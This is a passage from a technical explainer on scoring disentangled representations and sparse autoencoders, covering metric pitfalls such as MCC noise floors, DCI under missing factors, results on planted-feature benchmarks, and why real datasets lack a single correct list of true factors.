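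Correlation between factors can raise or lower MCC. Joshi and colleagues state that the MCC of a mixed encoder approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1 or −1, which is true of the units above but not of every mix. The rotated unit u₂ is the difference between size and position, so it correlates less with either factor as the two become more alike. The MCC of the rotated units falls from 0.71 at ρ = 0 to 0.60 at ρ = 0.9, although random mixes rarely cancel what the factors share so exactly.

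DCI disentanglement was less sensitive to the correlation, but it fell close to zero unless the mixing was slight. R² was unaffected, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it when factors are correlated. But R² is stable here only because it gives every invertible linear mix a perfect score, so it can't show whether each unit represents one factor.

If both the generator and the encoder are linear, multiplying their matrices shows how much of each factor enters each unit. The Amari distance measures how far this product is from a matrix that only reorders and rescales the factors. Correlation between the factors can't affect the distance, because the calculation doesn't use their values. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) reports the distance alongside MCC. *Independent mechanism analysis* extends it to nonlinear encoders by comparing derivatives.

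*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score called T-MEX for factors that influence one another. For each pair of a factor and a unit, a statistical test checks whether the unit still depends on the factor once all the other factors are known. The score is the number of pairs whose result differs from the intended pattern, so lower is better. With three factors and three units, six pairs should show no dependence, and tests at the 5 per cent level would give 0.3 false positives on average. T-MEX can detect that z₁ + 0.5z₂ depends on size even when size and position are strongly correlated. But it counts a weak dependence the same as a strong one, and with enough data the tests will detect very weak ones.

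### Missing factors

The second test removed units. Suppose an encoder has a unit that perfectly matches one of ten independent factors, and has no information about the other nine. Joshi and colleagues' version of MCC gives this encoder a perfect score of 1, because it averages only over the matched pairs. Dividing by the number of true factors instead would give 0.1, and R² also gives about 0.1.

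The paper contradicts itself about how DCI disentanglement scores an encoder that loses factors. According to the caption of its first figure, the score is perfect even when nine of the ten factors are lost, and an appendix contains a proof that the score tends to 1. But in the main text and the accompanying plot, the score declines steadily as the encoder loses factors.

The scaling of the importances probably explains this. With raw lasso weights, which Eastwood and Williams used, a factor that the probe can't predict gets weights near zero, so it hardly counts in the average and D is 1. Random-forest importances add up to 1 for each factor, even one that the forest can't predict, so the single remaining unit gets full importance for all ten factors and D is 0. Eastwood and colleagues made this scaling part of the definition.

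With this scaling, D declines gradually as the encoder drops factors. If the importances for each missing factor are spread evenly over the remaining units, D is 0.86 when the encoder keeps nine of the ten factors and 0.35 when it keeps five. Joshi and colleagues mention a lasso probe in one place and boosted trees in another, so their two statements may each be correct for a different version of the score. With either version, informativeness falls when factors are missing, so D should always be reported with it.

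An encoder can omit a factor without losing information if that factor can be computed from the others. When one factor was the cube of another and the encoder dropped either one, R² and D correctly stayed near 1. But both scores fell when the missing factor depended on two others, as voltage does on current and resistance, even though no information was lost. A better probe could in principle learn such a relationship, so the drop is partly due to the probe.

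### Extra units

In the third test, the encoder had more units than factors, as SAEs usually do. Joshi and colleagues made every unit a linear mix of all five factors. With 1.5 times as many units as factors, DCI disentanglement was about 0.42. With ten times as many, it was about 0.80, although the units were just as mixed.

This is probably because a large set of random mixes includes some that are nearly pure. Among 50 random mixes of five independent factors, the best unit for each factor typically correlates with it at about 0.9. A probe can put most of its weight on those few units, and D gives little weight to units that the probes don't use. The same effect raises MCC. A high score then correctly indicates that some units are nearly pure, but it gives no information about the rest. This matters if someone later picks a unit at random and interprets it.

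Extra units can also make a score too low. In another encoder, each factor had its own group of units, such as the factor's sine and cosine. Each group determined its factor exactly, but no single unit did. The MCC was about 0.85 with two units per factor and 0.65 with ten, while D stayed near 1. When an encoder has extra units, Joshi and colleagues recommend using several scores and comparing the results with those of an encoder that has one unit per factor.

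### Noise

The final test used units that were pure noise, which ought to score zero. For an unrelated factor and unit, the correlation in a sample of n examples varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. MCC selects the best of m units for each factor, and the largest of m such correlations has a magnitude of about

√(2 log m / n),

where log is the natural logarithm. This is the noise floor of MCC when there are many more units than factors. For m = 4,096 units, the width of a typical language model's activations, and n = 500 examples, it is √(2 × 8.32 / 500) = 0.18.

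In Joshi and colleagues' formula, the floor depends more on the number of examples, n, than on the number of units, m. Doubling the units to 8,192 raises the floor only from 0.18 to 0.19, because the formula uses the logarithm of m, while ten times as many examples would lower it to 0.06. The formula therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the ratio m/n determines the floor and that MCC is unreliable when the ratio exceeds about 0.1. At a ratio of 0.5, the floor is 0.48 for ten units and 20 examples, but 0.06 for 2,048 units and 4,096 examples. The theoretical values they list for different ratios match a fixed m of 10, with n falling from 100 to 10, so only the number of examples changes.

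The paper also reports an MCC of 0.83 for noise at a ratio of 0.5, with as many factors as units. If this means ten units and 20 examples, the figure is too high. The squared correlation between unrelated variables averages 1/(n − 1), here 1/19, so the squares of all 100 correlations add up to about 5.3 on average. For an MCC of 0.83, the squares of the ten matched correlations would have to add up to at least 6.9. Noise would score about 0.83 with only four examples. The paper holds out a fifth of the data for some scores, which would be four of the 20 examples, but it does not mention doing this for MCC. Noise can get a high MCC in a tiny sample, but this figure shouldn't be applied to a test with hundreds of examples.

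For SAEs, on the other hand, the formula can be too optimistic, because it assumes roughly Gaussian correlations. Suppose a feature is present in 5 of 500 examples, and each of 4,096 units fires on one example chosen at random. About 41 units will fire on one of the five by chance, and each will have a correlation of 0.45 with the feature.

Choosing the matching on one set of examples and computing the correlations on another removes most of this bias. With 500 new examples, dense noise would score about 0.04 instead of 0.18. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* pairs the units and factors before splitting the data, so its split protects against overfitting the small networks but not against this bias.

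On pure noise, R² stays near zero if the researcher computes it on held-out examples, but DCI is less reliable. When Carbonneau and colleagues tested DCI on pure noise with eight factors and 20,000 examples, a lasso probe gave disentanglement and completeness scores above 0.3. The probe's weights were presumably tiny, but these two scores depend only on the weights' relative sizes, so only DCI's informativeness score shows that the probe has learned nothing.

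### Which scores to report together

The choice of score can change which model ranks highest. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of settings on each of two image datasets and ranked them by each score. Some rankings agreed only weakly, and others were partly reversed.

Reporting several scores helps identify what went wrong. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports MCC with three kinds of correlation, along with R² and all three DCI scores. If R² is high and MCC is low, the units probably contain the factors but mix them together. If MCC is much higher with Spearman than with Pearson correlation, individual units track individual factors on a distorted scale. High disentanglement with low informativeness points to missing factors or noise. An SAE evaluation should also measure when the units fire, because cosine similarity doesn't test the encoder.

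The report should name the probe and give the numbers of factors, units and examples, since all of these affect the scores. Carbonneau and colleagues also recommend reporting each factor's score separately. An average of 0.8 could mean that every factor is slightly mixed, or that four factors are perfect and the fifth is missing.

Every score needs a noise baseline, because a useless representation can score above zero. Joshi and colleagues suggest scoring a random encoder with the same numbers of factors, units and examples. For sparse units, a better baseline keeps the real units and shuffles the factor values across examples, which breaks any relationship between units and factors but preserves how often each unit fires. An MCC of 0.3 would be well above what noise produces with 4,096 dense units and 500 examples, but noise alone could produce it with ten units and 20 examples.

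## What do sparse autoencoders recover when the true features are planted?

To test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers plant known features in artificial activations and then look for them in the trained dictionary.

### Making artificial activations

The recipe is to draw a dictionary of directions, decide which features fire on a given example, and add up the directions of those that do:

a = b + s₁m₁w₁ + … + s_N m_N w_N.

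Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1. The indicator sᵢ is 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it doesn't, mᵢ is how strongly it fires, and b is a constant offset.

The task is harder when the features interfere more. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. When k features fire at similar strength, they add interference of about √(k/n) times that strength to a reading along any other feature's direction. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, this factor is about 0.45, so an absent feature can easily appear to be active at about half strength.

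In the simplest synthetic data, each feature fires independently with its own probability pᵢ. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench adds complications that they expect in language models, including correlated firing. The generator draws correlated Gaussian numbers gᵢ, one for each feature, and a feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold chosen to make that happen with probability pᵢ. For a feature that fires 5 per cent of the time, the threshold is 1.64. In the standard configuration, the correlation between two features' Gaussian numbers is weak, typically about 0.05.

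Parent and child features create a much stronger dependence. For example, "golden retriever" can fire only if "dog" does, and "dog" only if "animal" does. The standard configuration has 128 trees, each with a root and three generations of descendants. Every parent has four children, which makes 128 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 10,880 features. Siblings never fire together, and a child fires more strongly when its parent fires strongly. Another 5,504 features belong to no tree, for a total of 16,384 in 768 dimensions.

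The benchmark also has a long tail of rare features. Base firing rates fall from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest, in proportion to the inverse square root of the feature's rank. On average, 34 features fire at once.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active per example. They trained SAEs with 3,200 units and a target of 20 active units, so both the dictionary's width and its sparsity matched the planted data. They then looked for planted features with a cosine above 0.8 to some unit. In 100 dimensions, random directions practically never come that close by chance.

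They compared TopK with three other architectures. BatchTopK keeps the largest units across a whole batch rather than for each example, so some examples can use more units than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each unit and sets the unit's activation to zero when it falls below that threshold. Matryoshka trains several nested dictionaries at once, and each has to reconstruct the input activation by itself. This encourages the SAE to put common features in the smallest dictionary.

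When all features fired at the same rate, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although each of these three methods explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations.

TopK's success on the equal-rate task shows that the data contain enough information to identify the directions and that ordinary training can find them. The other architectures' failures must therefore come from their training objectives or from the optimisation. Starting BatchTopK from TopK's dictionary and comparing the losses would help distinguish between these two causes.

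Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to its hard limit on active units, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The limit doesn't help by matching the true number of active features, which varies across examples with a standard deviation of about 4.5 and is exactly 20 on only about 9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, which can adapt to this variation, still failed.

In the second experiment, the features' firing rates ranged from about one example in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three methods recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. But all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so variance explained did not reflect the difference in recovery.

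The remaining features fire so rarely that recovering them would do little to reduce the loss. The rarest 57 per cent of features account for only about 1.4 per cent of all firings, and so for about the same share of the variance. The most common 9 per cent account for about 59 per cent. Reconstructing those common features alone, even perfectly, would therefore explain less variance than the 71 per cent that the weaker SAEs explained, so part of that 71 per cent must come from units that don't correspond to planted features.

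### Is the unequal-rate task solvable?

The study doesn't show that any method could recover all 3,200 features when they are active at unequal rates. The best evidence comes from a related test in *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which planted between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time, and varied how unequal the rates were. The paper's own method recovered the features' directions and strengths almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including the most unequal ones.

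The method, ConSDL, uses an iterative search instead of an encoder to find a sparse set of strengths that reconstructs each activation with the current dictionary. It then refits those strengths without the sparsity penalty, which would shrink them, and updates the dictionary. An extra penalty applies when two units that fire together point in similar directions.

Long tails therefore don't in themselves make recovery impossible. But Choi and colleagues' test was easier than Korznikov and colleagues', with less interference (about 0.28 times a feature's strength instead of 0.45) and a less extreme tail. In its hardest setting, the rarest feature should fire roughly once in 2,000 examples, whereas half of Korznikov and colleagues' features are rarer than that. We don't yet know how much of TopK's 57 per cent shortfall a better method could remove.

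Rare features are hard to recover partly because of how SAEs learn. A unit's direction improves only on examples where its feature fires, so a rare feature produces small average updates. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, analyse plain gradient descent with the firing pattern held fixed. They prove that the ratio of the slowest direction's learning time to the fastest's is at least the ratio of the most common feature's frequency to the rarest's. That frequency ratio is about 20,000 in Korznikov and colleagues' data. For Adam, the optimiser behind many SAEs, a simplified analysis reduces the bound to roughly the square root of the frequency ratio, which would be about 140 for the same data. Vafaii and colleagues' method, BeFOND, rescales the updates to compensate for rarity.

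Choi and colleagues' results also show that TopK does not always succeed when features are equally frequent. With 3,072 such features, the average cosine between TopK's units and the planted directions was 0.98. It fell to 0.81 with 6,144 features, 0.23 with 9,216 and 0.18 with 12,288. Random dictionaries of that last size would score nearly 0.14. A standard SAE with a sparsity penalty did better at the two largest sizes, scoring 0.78 and 0.37. TopK had succeeded in Korznikov and colleagues' test with twice as many features per dimension, so that ratio alone can't explain the low scores. The number of active features and the amount of training may matter too.

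### What SynthSAEBench found

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each SAE with 4,096 units on 200 million artificial activations, using five seeds per setting. They tested BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, a standard SAE with a penalty on the total size of its units, and a matching-pursuit SAE. Matching pursuit picks the unit whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that unit's contribution, and repeats on what remains.

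Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, with a highest F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting features and a highest MCC, computed from the cosines between directions, of 0.78. Linear probes, which learn from labelled examples, reached an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison isn't exact, because each SAE unit is scored on the feature it matches best, and several units can match the same feature. But the probes show that a linear reading of the activations can detect these features almost perfectly, so the SAEs' lower scores don't come from missing information.

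Later work nearly closed the gap in F1. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 propose and test changes in a loop, which raised F1 to 0.97 and MCC to 0.84. One change was an encoder that refines its first estimate over a few steps. A commenter on the post reported an F1 of 0.989 from a similar search, which found a way to switch off active units that contribute little to the reconstruction. Chanin suspects that the first search fitted this benchmark too closely, and had not been able to confirm the gains on language models.

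Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five patterns that the original results share with SAEs trained on language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs score well on feature quality despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly on feature quality.
- Supervised probes detect concepts better than SAE units do.
- Allowing more units to fire makes them miss fewer occurrences of their features, but also causes more false alarms.
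- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

This agreement suggests that the generator captures something relevant. It doesn't show that the settings are realistic, because the main ranking changed little when the researchers varied the correlations, firing rates and tree depth. One exception was that the standard SAE had the best MCC when the spread of firing strengths was very large, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain.

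### Good reconstruction without recovery

An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when its directions are wrong, because so many combinations of units are available. There are about 5 × 10⁵¹ ways to pick 20 units out of 3,200, and in a space of only 100 dimensions, some wrong combination will often come close to the activation.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping all 16,384 features, which made the feature directions overlap more. As the overlap grew, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more of the variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. The other SAEs explained less of the variance. They attribute the matching-pursuit result to its flexible selection taking advantage of chance overlaps between directions.

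They suggest that more expressive encoders overfit easily, which might be why simple linear encoders are hard to beat. This isn't a general rule, though, because recovery also depends on the form of the search and how many steps it runs. ConSDL and BeFOND both search iteratively for the best units, and both recovered features better than standard SAEs. In Chanin's search with Claude, a few refinement steps helped, but more than three tended to improve reconstruction while making the units match the planted features less well.

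Some iteration should help in principle, because overlapping features can be alternative explanations for the same evidence. Vafaii and colleagues compare this to wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the grass is just as wet. They prove that if two features overlap without being parallel, no single weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, followed by a fixed function, can always give the correct probability that one of them is present. Most SAE encoders compute each unit's activation this way. TopK is an exception, because whether a unit fires depends on all the others. This may contribute to its advantage, but the proof concerns the encoder and doesn't explain why the other SAEs learned the wrong dictionary.

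Choi and colleagues separated dictionary errors from encoder errors by keeping trained dictionaries fixed and replacing the encoder with an iterative search. For TopK with 3,072 features, where the dictionary was nearly correct, the correlation between true and inferred feature strengths rose from 0.86 to 0.95. With 12,288 features, where the dictionary was close to random, the correlation stayed at 0.02, so a better encoder can't make up for a bad dictionary after training.

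An SAE can also reconstruct well by using too many units. The SAEs in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* matched few planted features closely, yet they reconstructed the activations almost perfectly in all 200 training runs. They used about ten times as many active units as there were active features. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs failed even with the correct average number of active units, so matching the sparsity does not guarantee recovery either.

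A researcher who stops training an SAE when its reconstruction error levels off may stop too early, because more data can still improve the features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that the amount of data an SAE needs depends on the goal, and that features become more reproducible across runs with more data.

### Why the two studies look so different

Korznikov and colleagues report that most architectures recover less than a tenth of the features, while some of the same architectures score respectably on SynthSAEBench. The studies differ in their data, their SAEs and how they measure recovery. The overlap and interference figures below are calculated for random directions, except for SynthSAEBench's overlap, which the paper reports.

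| | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 |
| Planted features | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Average number active | 20 | 34 |
| Average cosine with the most similar other feature | about 0.37 | about 0.15 |
| Interference relative to a feature's strength | about 0.45 | about 0.21 |
| Lowest firing rate | equal rates: 1 in 160; unequal: about 1 in 316,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
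| Dependence between features | none | correlations and trees |
| SAE units | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Measure of recovery | share of all planted features with a cosine above 0.8 | average cosine of 4,096 matched pairs; F1 |

SynthSAEBench's features are more complicated, but they interfere with each other only about half as much, and the rarest fire far more often. These differences probably make its common features easier to find.

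The measures differ at least as much. An MCC of 0.78 is possible even if no feature passes a threshold of 0.8. MCC also leaves out features without a matching unit, so an SAE with 4,096 units could score 1 after recovering only 25 per cent of the planted features. Shi and colleagues warn that a recovery percentage depends on how the researcher matches the directions. They add that the sparsity level that gives the best directions may not give the most accurate firing.

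Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench and scored them by the average cosine between each planted feature and its closest unit. With 100 active units, TopK scored 0.83, JumpReLU 0.50, BatchTopK 0.49 and Matryoshka 0.38. With 20, the scores were 0.64, 0.44, 0.32 and 0.31, in the same order. Matryoshka scored lowest in both cases, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it the best of the architectures they tested. Their tests did not include plain TopK.

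The data can't explain this reversal, since both groups used the same benchmark. The appendix with these results doesn't give the width of the SAEs, but TopK's score suggests that it was well above 4,096. With 4,096 units, four planted features would have to share each unit on average, and a unit's direction can't have an average cosine much above 0.5 with four nearly perpendicular features. Training details may also matter, since Matryoshka SAEs tend to have units that almost never fire when the sparsity is high, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso modified the training to reduce this. Until someone runs both versions with the same width and the same score, neither ranking is strong evidence about the architectures themselves.

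### Must a narrow SAE mix features?

The SAEs in SynthSAEBench have 4,096 units, too few to represent all 16,384 features, so imperfect scores may reflect the lack of space rather than a fault in the SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs for language models always have fewer units than there are true features, and they regard clean recovery under these conditions as the problem to solve.

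An SAE with fewer units than there are features has to leave some out, but it doesn't have to mix the ones it keeps. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audits the scores used on language models and constructs an ideal SAE with 4,096 units, which copy the directions and activations of the 4,096 most common features. This SAE has perfect MCC and F1 scores.

Mixing the features reduces the reconstruction error, so training doesn't lead to this solution. Suppose a parent feature always fires with strength 1, and a child feature in a perpendicular direction fires with strength 1 half of those times. The SAE has one unit for both, which fires with constant strength whenever the parent does. If the unit points along the parent's direction, the squared error is 0 when the child is absent and 1 when it is present, or 0.5 on average. If the unit adds half of the child's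 direction, the error is always 0.25, but the unit's cosine with the parent is only 0.89.

SynthSAEBench gives an SAE many opportunities to do this. The 4,096 most common features include every parent in the trees but only 1,408 of the 8,192 features in the last generation. The other 6,784 last-generation features can fire only when their parents, which the SAE should represent, are also firing.

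The example also shows how F1 can reach 0.97 while MCC stays at 0.84. The mixed unit fires exactly when the parent does, so it detects the parent perfectly, but its direction is distorted. To estimate how much of this distortion is unavoidable, Chanin gave a decoder with 4,096 units the true activations and trained only its directions. Its MCC was about 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the best original SAE. More than half of that SAE's shortfall from a perfect score would therefore remain even with a perfect encoder, as long as the SAE is this narrow and learns by minimising reconstruction error.

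The objection is therefore right that users should compare the MCC with 0.87 rather than 1. It is less convincing as a defence of SAEs, since researchers chose the loss that rewards mixing and could change it. Giving SAEs enough units does not solve the problem either. When Vafaii and colleagues ran SynthSAEBench with 16,384 units, one for each planted feature, BeFOND still outscored the standard SAEs they tested on MCC and F1, including F1 on the rarest quarter of features, so those SAEs had not recovered everything. Korznikov and colleagues also used one unit per feature, and their data had no correlations or trees to encourage mixing, yet three of the four SAE architectures recovered almost nothing.

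## Why do real datasets have no true factors to compare with?

All the tests so far compared learned units with factors that a researcher had chosen. Real data comes without a list of true factors, for four reasons. Sometimes the factors exist but nobody recorded them. In other cases, better records would not help because no single list is correct.

### Nobody recorded the process

A photograph of a face depends on the person, the lighting, the camera and much else, but the camera saves only the image. Researchers have to add any labels afterwards. CelebA, a widely used set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, comes with 40 true-or-false attributes such as "bald", "pointy nose" and "attractive". The direction of the light and the angle of the head affect most of the face but aren't on the list, so a unit that tracked the lighting perfectly would match none of the labels.

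The labels are also unreliable. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two people independently labelled 1,000 of the images. They disagreed about eyeglasses on only 3 images, all of which showed glasses pushed up onto the head. They disagreed about "attractive" on 377 images, and about "high cheekbones" on 512, which is about as many as if they had tossed coins. A unit that exactly reproduced one person's judgments of attractiveness would match the other's on only 62 per cent of the images.

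Even where people agree, CelebA's labels are often wrong. Wu and colleagues had two people agree on the correct labels for samples of images. By that standard, 43 per cent of the "bald" labels were wrong, and 39 per cent of the faces labelled as bearded had no beard. Scored against these labels, a perfect detector of baldness would seem to miss 43 per cent of bald people. Kim and Mnih say that human labels may also leave out factors that people find hard to identify.

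Real data can have known factors if researchers control the process that produces it. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) uses a physical system with known control inputs, so researchers can compare learned units with the actual settings. They have no such control over celebrity photographs or internet text.

### Several lists can be right

Even a complete record may not single out one list of factors. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a current flowing through a resistor. Sensors measure the ambient temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. Two laws connect these quantities:

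R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀))  and  V = IR,

where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α describes how strongly the material responds to temperature. Here are some readings for R₀ = 100 ohms, T₀ = 20 °C and α = 0.004 per degree.

| Temperature (°C) | Resistance (ohms) | Current (amperes) | Voltage (volts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 45 | 110 | 0.10 | 11 |
| 45 | 110 | 0.20 | 22 |
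| 20 | 100 | 0.22 | 22 |

Each law removes one degree of freedom, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. Temperature and current determine the other two, but so do resistance and voltage. For example, 110 ohms and 22 volts imply 45 °C and 0.20 amperes. Of the six possible pairs, only temperature and resistance do not determine the other two quantities, because neither gives any information about the current.

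A method that returns T and I has therefore found everything that varies, and one that returns all four has found four real, measurable quantities. Joshi and colleagues consider both answers valid and argue that the choice depends on the task. Two units are enough to compress the data, but an engineer who wants to know whether the voltage is safe would prefer to have a unit for voltage.

A fixed list of labels would make one of these methods look wrong. If the list contains all four quantities, the method with two units seems to miss half of them. If it contains only T and I, a unit for voltage seems to mix two factors because voltage changes with both, even though voltage is as real a quantity as current.

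Knowing what causes what would narrow the choice. If the weather sets the temperature and a power supply sets the current, T and I are causes, and R and V are effects. If the supply sets the voltage instead, the current is an effect. Either circuit could produce the same readings.

### Real factors depend on one another

The laws of the resistor are exact, but most relationships between real factors are looser. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of body height and foot length. Tall people tend to have long feet, partly because age and sex affect both. We can still imagine a tall person with small feet, so we think of height and foot length as two factors. A method given only the data may combine them into a single factor for size.

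Träuble and colleagues prove that a model with independent units, like a standard VAE, cannot fit such data perfectly unless it mixes the factors. If one unit depended only on height and the other only on foot length, the units would be correlated, as height and foot length are. A model that treated them as independent would generate too many tall people with tiny feet. But if height and foot length are jointly Gaussian, and we measure each in standard deviations from its average, their sum and difference are independent. A model could then fit the data perfectly with one unit for the sum (overall size) and another for the difference (foot length relative to height).

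Researchers experimented with adding correlations to the standard synthetic images. In one version of 3D Shapes, they strongly correlated the object's size with the viewing angle. They trained 180 models on this version, and even the one with the best DCI score had two units that each mixed size and angle.

Träuble and colleagues still want methods to separate such factors, partly because a user may apply the representation to people of another age or sex, for whom height and foot length are related differently. This is a good reason, but it concerns future uses, which a method can't learn about from the training data.

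### How many factors, and how fine?

Someone also has to decide how finely to divide the factors. Earlier work on sequences such as videos mostly separated what stays constant, such as a person's identity, from what changes, such as the facial expression. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) divides identity further, for example into age and sex, and facial movement into smile intensity, head movement and speed. Nothing in the video determines where to stop. Barami and colleagues note that the number of factors may in theory be unbounded, but assume a finite number for practical purposes.

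For videos without labels, they use an AI model that handles both images and text to propose the factors and their possible values, such as blonde, grey and brown for hair colour. The list therefore depends on the AI model, and a different list could change how the same unit is judged. For example, a single unit for identity is perfect if identity counts as one factor, but it mixes two factors if age and sex count separately.

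### What a mismatch with the labels means

If a true factor exists, a mismatch means that either the unit or the label is wrong, and a closer look can often show which one. Wu and colleagues corrected many labels by having people look at the images again.

If no single list of factors is correct, a unit may fail to match a label even though neither is wrong. More accurate measurements of temperature and current will not make a unit that encodes voltage match either of them. Relabelling also won't produce a true value for "attractive", since people's tastes differ. For "high cheekbones", the height is a fact about the face, but the cut-off for "high" is a convention. A unit could measure the height more accurately than any annotator and still not match any annotator's labels.

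It helps to check whether the units and the labels can be computed from each other. Resistance and voltage can be computed from temperature and current, and vice versa, so the mismatch loses no information. But this check isn't enough, because the rotated units from the first section, which mix position and size, also pass it. Voltage is a more plausible factor than those mixtures because it appears in simple laws and an experimenter can set it directly.

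### The same problem inside a network

Researchers can read and change every weight and activation in a trained network, which they can't do with the process behind a photograph. But they have no list of the features the network uses. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that without known features, nobody can verify whether an SAE's units are genuine or artefacts of reconstruction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the goal as "carving neural networks at their joints", but finds that current methods lack a solid theoretical basis for doing so.

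One difficulty is that the units change with the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger SAE, three narrower units replaced it, one of which responded to letters and another to digits. Researchers call this feature splitting. As with identity in the videos, it is unclear whether to count base64 as one feature or three.

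Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find *canonical* units, a set that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They first moved units from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A unit added new information if the reconstruction improved, and duplicated something already there if it got worse. Larger SAEs had units of both kinds. In one SAE with 1,536 units, 657 of them, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE half that size, so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

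A larger dictionary may also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six units, with two active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine units, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. Training favours the second solution because it is sparser, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four other directions. A unit for Albert Einstein, for example, became a combination of scientists, famous people, German and a few other themes. Given descriptions of a unit's parts, a language model picked the right unit out of five 73 per cent of the time. This shows that many units can be divided meaningfully. But the sums explained only 55 per cent of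 the variance in the directions, and dividing a direction doesn't show that the network computes with the parts.

Some concepts also need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it for arithmetic with days. Adding two days corresponds to two sevenths of a turn. Neither coordinate is meaningful alone. If Monday has the highest value on one axis, for example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value on it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that an SAE can represent such a shape with a small group of units that together span all of it, or with many units that each cover a part. The circle could therefore count as one two-dimensional feature, two units, or seven units.

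Even the circle is disputed. The 2024 paper found that it reflects a continuous notion of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) found instead that sensitivity to small changes has seven minima, one at each weekday, which suggests separate points. Moving an activation around the ring also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

### The case for a definite set of features

One view, often called realism, is that a network has a definite set of features and that better methods will find them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues for this view in detail. It assumes that each activation is an exact weighted sum of feature directions, that at most K features are active at once, and that the directions are distinct enough for the activation to determine which features are present.

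They prove that this description is essentially unique if every combination of K features occurs with freely varying strengths. No alternative of the same kind can describe the data with fewer than K active features, and one with a smaller dictionary needs at least 2K on some inputs. For example, if a language had a single word for "tree beside a sidewalk", that word would be efficient when the two appear together, but describing a lone tree would take a second word that means "without the sidewalk".

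Peng and colleagues predicted from their theory that a small SAE would find the most common features, and that larger ones would keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 units had a match in every larger SAE. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of the directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis.

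The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting will return in a large enough SAE. This happened with a unit for words that begin with "a", which was present in the smallest SAE, was replaced by units for narrower prefixes such as "ab" and "ap" in a medium-sized one, and reappeared in the largest. The effect vanished when the smaller SAEs could use as many active units as the largest, so splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit on active units.

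These results are evidence against the idea that SAE units simply become narrower as the dictionary grows, but weaker evidence that the stable units are the network's basic features. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. A unit that blends two perpendicular features equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would match either one. Stable units could also reflect patterns in language rather than the way the network computes.

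The theorem also doesn't cover the coloured shapes. No shape is both red and blue, so not every combination of features occurs. For parent and child features, such as "dog" and "greyhound", Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result. The data can determine when each feature is active, but not its exact direction.

### The case for useful descriptions

The other, more pragmatic view treats a decomposition as one useful description among several, as with the resistor. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reaches this conclusion because many units change from one training run to the next. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task.

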